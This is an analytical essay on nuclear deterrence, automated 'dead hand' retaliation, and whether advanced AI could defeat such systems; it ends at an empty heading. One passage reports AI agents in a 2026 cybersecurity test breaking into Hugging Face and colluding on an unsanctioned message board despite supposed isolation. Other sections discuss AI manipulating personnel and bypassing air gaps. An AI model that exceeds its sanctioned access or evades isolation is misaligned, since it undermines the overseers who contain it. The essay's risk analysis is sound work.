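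In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach Washington. He already had plenty of these, and better missiles would have taken several more years. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. He gave both motives in his memoirs, and historians disagree about which mattered more.

The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba was a poor way to secure retaliation. The missiles stood in the open, where an American spy plane photographed them before most were ready to fire, and American bombers could have destroyed many on the ground. They would mainly have given the Soviet Union more warheads within range of the United States, which American leaders could easily take as preparation for an attack. The crisis that followed was probably the closest the two countries came to nuclear war. Khrushchev removed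 the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Soviet Union then built a large force at home, which Khrushchev had tried to avoid. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, most of them in silos, and a growing fleet of missile submarines. The buildup was slow and very expensive, but it made a disarming strike much harder.

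More accurate American missiles made Soviet silos vulnerable again. By the early 1980s the United States was improving the guidance of its Minuteman missiles and developing the MX, which could carry ten warheads and land them within about 100 metres of their targets. Silos protect missiles from warheads that land farther away, but strengthening them would not have helped much against hits that close.

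Soviet planners hardened their silos further, prepared to launch sooner, relied more on submarines, and made some missiles mobile. The truck-mounted Topol missile entered service in 1985, and a rail-based missile followed two years later. The Perimeter system, which protected the launch order, also dates from these years.

The trains carried only 36 missiles in all, and Russia retired them in the 2000s, but it still relies on trucks. Mobile missiles also made arms control harder, because inspectors could not easily count them. American negotiators initially proposed banning them. The 1991 START treaty allowed them, but it limited where the launchers could be based and required notice of some of their movements. Those rules gave the United States confidence in its count while letting Russia hide the missiles in a crisis.

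### China: tunnels first, silo fields later

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. American officials understood that he wanted a deterrent. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study from October 1963 concluded that nuclear weapons would have "direct military value" to China by deterring attacks on its territory.

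For decades after its first test in 1964, China chose to hide a small arsenal instead of building a large one. It stored missiles in caves and tunnels, and crews would have rolled them out to launch. In the early 1980s it put its first intercontinental missiles in a handful of silos, reportedly with dummy silos nearby. In the 2000s it added a road-mobile intercontinental missile and new missile submarines. State media have described a tunnel network of about 5,000 kilometres, though outsiders cannot confirm its length.

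The policy saved a great deal of money, but Chinese leaders could not be sure that any of their missiles would survive an attack. They had to hope that no enemy would be confident of finding them all. RAND had rejected this kind of reasoning for the United States, arguing that an enemy might attack even if unsure of success. It cited Japan, whose planners in 1941 debated whether the chance of success at Pearl Harbor was 60 or 40 percent. Most favoured the lower figure, and Japan attacked anyway. No one attacked China, but that may be because no one had a strong enough reason to.

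China's approach has changed since about 2020. In 2021 civilian analysts studying satellite images found about 300 new silos in three fields in northern and western China. American estimates of China's stockpile rose from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 a few years later. Many analysts think Chinese leaders feared that better American surveillance, precise conventional weapons and missile defences could together defeat a small hidden force. China may also want a larger arsenal to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan.

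Silos can help protect the deterrent of a state that fears surveillance, even though they are easy to find, because a disarming strike against them can require many warheads. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each of 300 silos would need 600, more than a third of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States until it expired in 2026. The attacker might have to target every silo even if many were empty. AI could not weaken this hedge by improving the search for launchers, because the silos' locations are already known.

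The new silos also give China a reason to launch on warning, and American officials now cite China's build-up as a reason to enlarge or adapt their own forces. If the United States responds with more warheads, China will have gained less safety than it expected.

### North Korea: retaliation by law

North Korea mainly fears decapitation, a strike that kills its leaders. South Korea has openly threatened those leaders and has a plan, called Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. American and South Korean forces have rehearsed a strike on the leadership in joint exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Kim Jong Un cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse (Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*).

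If only Kim Jong Un could order a launch, killing him could prevent retaliation, but an officer who shared that authority might use it without permission. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a balance between making the arsenal more useful and keeping it under highly personal rule.

The law that North Korea passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, but it also orders an automatic strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022) presents the country's nuclear forces as a way to prevent war, but the law's conditions for using them are broad. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists several, including an imminent attack on the nuclear command.

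North Korea has since reinforced Kim's formal authority over its nuclear forces through a constitutional revision adopted in March 2026 and published online that November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). The revision also codifies the country's description of itself as a "responsible" nuclear state (Han 2026, *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*). Outsiders do not know how the automatic strike would work, or whether any officer could carry it out without Kim.

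A law is easy to pass, but the arrangements needed to carry it out could be dangerous. Before Kim dies, someone else must already have working weapons and permission to use them, and analysts warned in 2022 that delegating launch authority in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation. The law also sets a lower threshold than Perimeter, which is designed to detect nuclear explosions. Under the law, a conventional raid on a command bunker could be enough to trigger a launch. If North Korean officers lost contact with Kim during such a raid, they might start a nuclear war while he was still alive.

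### Attacks on other countries' nuclear programs

Nuclear states have also considered or carried out attacks to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

| Attacker | Target | Target's nuclear weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China, 1963–64 | None until October 1964 | No attack |
| Soviet Union | China, 1969 | A small arsenal | No attack |
| Israel | Iraq, 1981 | None | Destroyed a reactor |
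| Israel | Syria, 2007 | None | Destroyed a reactor |
| Israel and the United States | Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Damaged nuclear sites |

The best-documented case is the American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear program. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials planned attacks as well as discussing them. President Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. After Khrushchev refused to cooperate against China in 1963, the CIA and the Pentagon studied air raids and sabotage by commandos from Taiwan. The military's plan for a conventional air attack required so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested considering nuclear weapons instead.

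Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did much to weaken the case for an attack. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known facilities would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson was too relaxed about a Chinese bomb, partly because losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

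American intelligence would also have been a poor guide for an attack. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China's first bomb used uranium, so destroying the suspected plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test. On 15 October 1964, the day before the test, CIA scientists wrote that one could come at any time and would probably happen within six to eight months. President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to avoid a war with China and was facing an election, had already decided against acting alone.

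In 1965 the US Navy predicted that China would have a basic missile submarine within a few years, and Navy leaders proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. They feared that China might fire on the United States and make the attack look Soviet. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

By 1969 the Soviet Union was thinking about attacking China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and China had a small number of nuclear weapons but no missile that could reach Moscow. In August, according to a National Security Archive account quoted in National Review, the KGB officer Boris Davydov asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering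 one. They may have been serious or may have wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, after the two governments had agreed to talks.

This is the only case in the table in which the target already had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack. China's few bombs may have helped deter it, but Soviet leaders also had to consider China's enormous army and the American reaction. President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert that October. He may have done so to discourage a Soviet strike on China, though another theory is that the alert was about Vietnam.

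Israel attacked rivals' nuclear programs when the rivals were much weaker. Its destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret program, which inspectors largely missed until 1991. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor was more successful, as Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, and this silence made it easier for Syria not to respond.

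In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and military leaders, and the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran had uranium enriched close to weapons grade but no bomb, and it responded with hundreds of conventional missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) connects the strikes to the need to detect a secret program before it matures. The strikes did not settle the dispute. Israel and the United States began a much wider war against Iran on 28 February 2026, although that war also had causes other than the nuclear program.

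### Two different fears

A state that fears losing its deterrent can hide its missiles, for example on better submarines, or protect its launch orders. These measures would do little about the usual worries over a rival's first bomb, such as losing a nuclear monopoly, facing a bolder enemy, or seeing other countries build bombs too.

By 1964 the United States had missiles in silos and at sea, and a few Chinese bombs could not have threatened them. In the debate about China, American officials worried instead that it would intimidate its neighbours and that India or Japan might build nuclear weapons in response. Israel, by contrast, is so small that a few nuclear explosions could destroy it, so its leaders could believe that their own weapons would survive and still find an Iraqi bomb intolerable.

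The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran are therefore weak evidence that a state would bomb a rival's AI program to save its own deterrent. They are better evidence of how a government might act if it feared what a rival could do with AI, even if its own arsenal were safe.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The four cases of hedging are also weaker evidence than they seem. China, North Korea, and the Soviet Union of 1962 could not have disarmed the United States, so their failure to attack does not show that they preferred to hedge. Only the United States in the early 1950s could realistically have attacked the source of its fear. It refused partly because its leaders and allies found the idea unacceptable, and another government might not share those objections.

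An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI program would target an unfinished capability, like the reactor at Osirak, but the owner could retaliate, like the Soviet Union. The closest parallel is the Soviet threat to China in 1969, and historians are still unsure how serious it was. Gavin (2019) warns in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historical work emphasizes context and uncertainty, which disappoints policymakers who want direct lessons from the nuclear past.

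The biggest difference from AI may be how much time these governments had. In 1954 the National Security Council expected Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 at the earliest, and more likely in 1963. RAND began its study of vulnerable bombers in 1951, nine years before the first Polaris submarine patrol. The Soviet Union took most of the 1960s to build a large silo force. None of these governments expected a rival to gain a decisive lead within a year or two, as some writers think AI might allow.

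States that wanted protection quickly tended to choose more dangerous measures. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because he did not want to wait for better long-range ones. Before the United States had many missile submarines, it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air and gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. A government that expected a rival's AI to threaten its arsenal within two years would also be tempted to take dangerous measures.

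## Could a superhuman adversary defeat an automated retaliation system?

An automated retaliation system works only if sensors detect an attack, a launch order reaches the weapons, and some weapons survive and get past the enemy's defences. An attacker needs to block only one of these steps, but must block it almost completely, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that even very advanced AI could reliably defeat the automated retaliation system of a state that had prepared for such an attack. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who studies AI and nuclear war, shares their doubt. Pimpale and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, think AI might succeed.

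### The links in the chain

| Link | What an attacker must achieve | How a defender can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Stop them from registering the attack | Use several kinds in many places |
| Communications | Cut every route until the weapons are gone | Keep separate networks and backup transmitters |
| People | Kill, deceive, blackmail or persuade them | Require several people to agree and name successors |
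| Launch order | Block it, or forge an order to stop | Use codes that only the sender and receiver know |
| Carriers (missiles, submarines, aircraft) | Find and disable nearly all of them at once | Hide them, move them and build decoys |
| Warhead delivery | Intercept nearly everything that gets away | Send more, change course in flight or use other routes |

If an automated retaliation system launches only when several kinds of sensor agree, an attacker would have to deceive all of them to cause a false launch, but could prevent retaliation for a real attack by blinding a single kind. In an interview on the radio station KBIA (2023), Geist said that faking a nuclear attack was still difficult because of how governments confirm that one is under way. The same checks could also make a real attack easier to hide.

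Communications are hard to cut completely. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker who broke into an NC3 network would probably have to stay hidden there until the day of the attack, and that being discovered could start a dangerous escalation. Fearon adds that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

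Automation reduces the number of officers an attacker must deceive, but the attacker could still target the programmers, technicians and suppliers who have access to the equipment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence could not count on persuading people, and that each attempt would risk exposure. Requiring several people to approve any change makes it harder to tamper with the system this way.

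Writers on AI discuss the weapons' carriers, such as submarines, more than any other link in a retaliation system. Suppose a state has five submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all five only 59 percent of the time. If retaliation would harm the attacker ten times as much as victory would benefit it, a strike would need a 91 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, which would require about a 98 percent chance against each submarine.

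After a breakthrough in AI, though, the chances of destroying each submarine might not be independent. A new detection method might find every submarine or none of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of working, the attacker would have a 90 percent chance of destroying all five, and five submarines would protect the state no better than one. Using different kinds of carrier protects against this better than adding more of the same kind.

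Missile defence has to be even more reliable. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, a defence must stop each one about 99.9 percent of the time. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could avoid interceptors by threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter. Carrying out that threat would be suicidal, and it is doubtful that it would work, because nuclear winter is thought to come mainly from the smoke of burning cities and a remote site would have little to burn.

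### Fearon's threats and responses

Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues compares some arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an argument assumes that AI can do anything physics allows, there is no point in discussing defences. Fearon illustrates this with an exchange of threats and responses.

To stop AI from breaking into an NC3 network and disabling it, Fearon would air-gap the network, which means physically separating it from all outside networks. Fearon has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people inside, but suspects that nuclear weapons would not be among the world's five biggest problems by then. If AI made missile defence perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Fearon writes that it "would really be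 something" if AI could detect every smuggler too.

Smuggled bombs would be a dangerous hedge, since the rival might find one and treat it as an act of war. Air gaps are more practical, but they can fail. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection, probably on portable drives. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a very capable AI is more likely to get around a security system's assumptions than to break a mathematical limit.

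Events in 2026 support that view. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

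These agents targeted ordinary computer networks, which are much easier to reach than a nuclear command system. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

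A simple dead hand would be harder to hack than the kind of AI system Lowther and McGiffin proposed, which would interpret an attack and pick a response. Missiles and their launch equipment can run on technology from the 1950s. A modern AI system would have far more software to protect, and an attacker might mislead it through its sensors without getting into its computers.

Fearon also relies on randomness. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice, however intelligent it is, because it lacks the information. A submarine captain could choose patrol routes the same way. But randomness protects only against prediction, so a good enough sensor could still find the submarine at sea.

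### An attack that no one can rehearse

A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that the attacker could not test together beforehand. In the interview, Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. An attacker also could not test malware on the real NC3 network without risking discovery, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

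The attacker could, however, rehearse parts of the attack. It could track submarines for months and check its estimates whenever one returned to port. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the United States was never able to destroy them all. Even so, its success in tracking them shows that a major nuclear power can remain vulnerable for years before it adapts.

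A defender can rehearse more easily than an attacker because it can test decoys and other countermeasures against its own forces. The attacker would have to plan without knowing which countermeasures it would face.

### Do the limits of computing protect the defender?

Geist argues that some of the attacker's problems would remain no matter how good AI became. To find hidden weapons, an attacker must combine reports from many sensors into a single picture, which is called sensor fusion. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons why more data might not be enough.

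One problem is that the data may be wrong. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore. They cannot test that theory with more data of the same doubtful quality. If a state hides 10 launchers among 90 decoys that give off identical signals, no computer can pick out the real ones, and the attacker has to hit all 100. Defenders could use AI to improve this kind of deception. A review in Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to confuse an enemy.

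The other reason is computational complexity. Each new report may help to rule out a false picture, but it also adds to the calculation. Geist argues that the computing time needed could grow faster than computers improve. If the calculation takes too long, the launchers will have moved before the attacker can use the result.

Lin cautions that the mathematical result applies to the worst case, and that problems on real battlefields may be easier to solve. Lin adds that an attacker may need only an approximate answer, which can take far less computing.

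Lin does not name the mathematical assumption behind Geist's argument, and this has become important because AI disproved one candidate in October 2026. Two assumptions are common in arguments of this kind:

- **P is not equal to NP.** Some problems have answers that a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This stronger claim concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

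OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. Geist's argument needs a new basis if it relies on the hypothesis, but is unaffected if it needs only the assumption that P is not equal to NP.

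A problem can be infeasible to solve even if its difficulty grows more slowly than exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm takes 2^√n steps for a problem with n variables, though the new algorithms may be faster or slower. With 10,000 variables it would take about 10^30 steps, and a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need some 40,000 years. With 2,500 variables the same computer would finish in about a millisecond, whereas an algorithm that took 2^n steps would effectively never finish. The refutation could therefore make some problems solvable in practice while leaving larger ones out of reach.

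Complexity arguments are easy to overstate. *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, a post on a personal blog, calls assigning interceptors to many warheads "fundamentally intractable". That may be true of finding the best assignment, but a defence needs only a good one. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's view that some of the attacker's problems may be impossible for any computer to solve, but is not sure he would go that far.

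The argument from missing information is stronger, because a faster algorithm cannot recover information that the data do not contain. But an attacker might collect better data. A new sensor or a spy could reveal a difference between launchers and decoys that the defender had overlooked.

### The case that AI could do it

According to Goldstein and Salib, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. They think this is possible but far from obvious, because the weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to a network. The drones would also have to reach submarines hundreds of feet underwater.

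Pimpale describes a more conventional attack. In the June 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes how a state with better AI might use that advantage.

The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's weapons are in known places. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would only have to search for a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast, or weapons released from orbit, could arrive in under 10 minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

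Interceptors would then have to stop whatever the victim managed to launch. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55 percent chance of success by Pimpale's figures. If each were aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 on average. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

It would be hard to deploy the enormous amount of hardware this plan needs and still surprise the victim. An attacker might disguise some orbital weapons as a space data centre, as Pimpale suggests, but rivals would notice 100,000 new satellites. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A worried state could disperse its mobile launchers long before then, and could quickly build tunnels and decoys. Pimpale replies that the attacker, with its stronger AI, would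 overcome each new defence faster than the victim could invent another.

An attacker would attract less attention if it only used AI to learn more from intelligence it already collected, as in Winter-Levy's example. The rival might leave its launchers in garrison because it saw no sign of change.

Even with much faster software development, the attacker Pimpale describes would still have to build and test satellites and interceptors. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research.

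Automation would help only partly against such an attack. A system that launched automatically on warning might save some silo missiles that leaders would be too slow to launch. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so it could not save missiles that the first warheads destroyed. It might still get an order to a surviving submarine, whose missiles would then have to get past the interceptors.

### A disarming strike without explosions

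A rival with advanced AI might disarm a state without causing a nuclear explosion, by corrupting the software that missiles depend on, sabotaging their parts or disabling launchers with drones. The leaders would still be alive and in contact with their forces, so a system like Perimeter would not activate. By the time anyone discovered the damage, the state might have no usable missiles left.

Designers could add more triggers, but those would have innocent causes too. Suppose explosion sensors give a false reading once in 10,000 days, and a command post accidentally loses contact with the leadership once in 1,000 days. If the faults are independent and the system requires both on the same day, it would launch by mistake about once every 27,000 years. A system that launched whenever it lost contact would do so by mistake about once every 2.7 years.

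A compromise would be to launch only after losing contact with both the leadership and many of the weapons. If each loss happened by accident once in 1,000 days, independently of the other, both would happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But a single failure in the communications network could cause both, so the real rate might be much closer to once in three years. Submarines increase the risk because they often stay silent on patrol to avoid detection.

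An attacker might also disable weapons one at a time over several months. The designers would have to decide how many losses should trigger a launch. If the number were low, ordinary breakdowns might trigger one, but if it were high, an attacker who learned it could stop just short of it.

Broad triggers are safer for steps that a government can reverse, such as alerting officers, dispersing launchers or inspecting missiles. Random inspections are especially useful against sabotage, because a disarming attack has to disable nearly every weapon. If a saboteur had disabled even half of a large missile force, the chance of ten randomly chosen missiles all being sound would be only about one in a thousand. Inspections would still miss malware that stayed dormant until the day of the attack.

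### A launch that someone must keep cancelling

Goldstein and Salib's dead hand launches unless someone keeps cancelling it. They do not describe in detail how it would work, but the basic idea is a timer that counts down to a launch. Before it reaches zero, the leaders send a coded cancellation. The system checks that the message is genuine and not a recording of an old one, then restarts the timer. If no valid message arrives in time, the system launches the weapons.

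Killing the leaders or cutting their communications makes retaliation less likely in most command systems, but it would cause a launch in this one. The system would not need explosion sensors, so it would work even if the attacker used only conventional weapons against the leadership. It would not detect silent sabotage of the missiles, because leaders who suspected nothing would keep sending cancellations. If they discovered the sabotage in time, they could retaliate with any remaining weapons by not sending the next cancellation.

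The danger is that anything that stops the message could start a nuclear war. Suppose the system wrongly misses one cancellation in a million. The chance of at least one accidental launch after n cancellations is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Interval between cancellations | Cancellations in 30 years | Chance of an accidental launch | Longest delay after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 1.6 million | 79% | 10 minutes |
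| 1 hour | About 263,000 | 23% | 1 hour |
| 1 day | About 11,000 | 1.1% | 1 day |
| 1 week | About 1,600 | 0.16% | 1 week |

Longer intervals between cancellations make accidents less likely but give an attacker more time. If the attacker struck just after a cancellation, it would have almost the whole interval to destroy the weapons. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, so even with hourly cancellations, missiles in silos might be destroyed before they could launch. With cancellations every ten minutes, some of them might survive long enough to launch, but the system would probably launch by accident within 30 years. This kind of dead hand is therefore better suited to submarines and well-hidden launchers, which might survive for a day or a week.

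Accidental launch would be less likely with a grace period, in which the system sounded an alarm after one missed cancellation and launched only after missing two in a row. If only one miss in a hundred came from a fault that lasted long enough to block the next message too, the 30-year risk with hourly cancellations would fall from 23 percent to about 0.3 percent. But an attacker would have up to two hours instead of one before the system launched. A grace period also would not help if someone deliberately kept blocking the messages, so a terrorist group that managed to do this could start a nuclear war without having nuclear weapons.

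### Forged cancellations and the cryptography of 2026

An attacker who had stolen or broken the codes could kill the leaders and keep sending cancellations in their name. Each forged cancellation would restart the timer, so the weapons would never launch.

How easily an attacker could forge a message depends on how the system checks it. One method is a digital signature, which relies on a mathematical problem that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. Quantum computers could eventually break the signatures most widely used today, so governments are moving to new ones, many based on mathematical structures called lattices.

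AI has made it harder to know how long any such signature will stay secure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results found by one of its Claude models, including a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the method does not break the new American standards, but said it expected the method to improve. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that separate, unpublished discoveries affect cryptography now in use. American officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptography but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

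A dead hand might have to operate for 30 years, and a rival that found a way to forge its signatures would have good reason to keep the discovery secret. The state might still believe its retaliation was certain long after the rival had learned to cancel it.

A safer method is to give the sender and receiver a secret list of random codes and use each code only once. A mathematical breakthrough would not help an attacker guess a random code. Fearon suggests a similar method with printed tables, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater would use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, against the most capable AI they consider. A one-time pad hides a message but does not prove who sent it, so a cancellation system would need codes that prove the sender's identity. A different 128-bit code for every hour of 30 years would take up only about 4 megabytes.

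The attacker could still try to steal the list from the people who make, transport or store it. The state could make theft harder by dividing each code among three officials, so that no one could send a cancellation alone. But if each official independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to supply their part of each daily cancellation, the 30-year risk of an accidental launch would rise from 1.1 percent to about 3.2 percent.

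## How could guaranteed retaliation start a war by accident?

A retaliation system can fail by doing nothing after a real attack or by launching when nobody has attacked. Many measures that make one failure less likely make the other more likely. For example, if a state lets a single sensor trigger retaliation, its weapons are more likely to fire after a real attack, but also more likely to fire because the sensor is faulty.

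Nuclear weapons must always be ready to fire on a proper order, but must never go off by accident or without permission. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), his statement to a US Senate committee, describes American measures to meet both requirements. The United States spends heavily on communications that could survive an attack. It also fits warheads with devices that block an explosion unless the weapon has gone through the physical effects of a real flight, and it has protected some weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code. These locks keep a thief from using a weapon, but they would also stop a legitimate crew that never received the code.

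American missile forces tend to prioritize preventing an unintended launch over ensuring that they can always launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires software safeguards that make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one. A dead hand tends to prioritize ensuring retaliation, even at a greater risk of an unintended launch.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

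Designers can try to avoid the dilemma by requiring several signs of an attack. Suppose a system checks three conditions. A real attack would have a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, and a fault would meet each one about once in 1,000 years. The table treats faults as coinciding if they happen in the same year. Its last column adds one event, expected once in 10,000 years, that meets all three conditions at once. That event could be a natural disaster, a software fault or a deliberate deception.

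| Conditions needed | Chance of launching after a real attack | Accidental launches if faults are independent | Accidental launches with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | Once in 330 years | Once in 320 years |
| Any two | 97.2% | Once in 330,000 years | Once in 9,700 years |
| All three | 72.9% | Once in a billion years | Once in 10,000 years |

If faults are independent, requiring any two conditions almost solves the problem, but the shared cause removes most of that safety. When the system requires all three conditions, the shared cause makes an accidental launch 100,000 times as likely. Requiring the faults to fall on the same day would not help. Chance alone would then produce an accident about once in 130 trillion years, but the shared cause would still produce one every 10,000 years.

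When the conditions have a shared cause, requiring all three instead of two adds very little safety and cuts the chance of retaliation from 97 to 73 percent. The extra condition adds more safety if the shared cause usually wouldn't trigger it. If it did so only one time in ten, requiring all three would reduce accidents to about once in 100,000 years.

### Why faults go together

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means their effects spread before operators can understand them. Backup equipment can increase the risk because it adds more parts that can interact.

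In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test this theory against a more hopeful one, that well-trained organisations that put safety first can run dangerous technology almost without accidents. He found that the record of close calls fitted Perrow's theory better. In his article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, excerpted by Farnam Street, Sagan warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact".

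An accident can happen even if no part breaks. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. A dead hand could go wrong in the same way. Its sensors might correctly detect a terrorist's nuclear bomb, its equipment might correctly report a broken link to the leadership, and an officer might correctly follow orders written without terrorists in mind.

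Leveson also points out that software and human errors, unlike failures of worn-out parts, are not random, so engineers cannot reliably estimate their probability. The rates in the table are therefore only illustrative. No government could know that its system will launch by mistake only once in 10,000 years.

### Does the record prove the optimists right?

No country has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had almost always been careful, and that luck does not explain the outcome. Leveson gives much of the credit to cautious engineers, who relied on simple mechanical devices and kept software out of the most critical functions. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that Perrow's theory is too pessimistic about what engineers can do.

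Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. It finds that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying instructions.

Years without nuclear war cannot settle this disagreement. Martin Hellman, who studies the risk of nuclear war, compares each year to the toss of a coin that might be heavily weighted. He had a record of 66 years without nuclear war, but if the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through that many years would be slightly better than even. Hellman therefore wants analysts to study near misses too, much as someone tossing a coin might notice that it wobbled on its edge before falling.

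The record is even weaker evidence about a dead hand, because by most accounts Perimeter is switched off most of the time and could not have caused an accident then. Both sides of the argument also credit people. Tertrais credits careful officials and Chatham House credits disobedient ones, but neither group would have a role in the automatic mode that General Khalin describes. According to Feaver, engineers have for decades been able to build a launch system that needs no people, but every generation of strategic leaders has considered the idea "foolhardy in the extreme". If Khalin is right, Russia's leaders may be an exception.

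### RAND's fault tree for Perimeter

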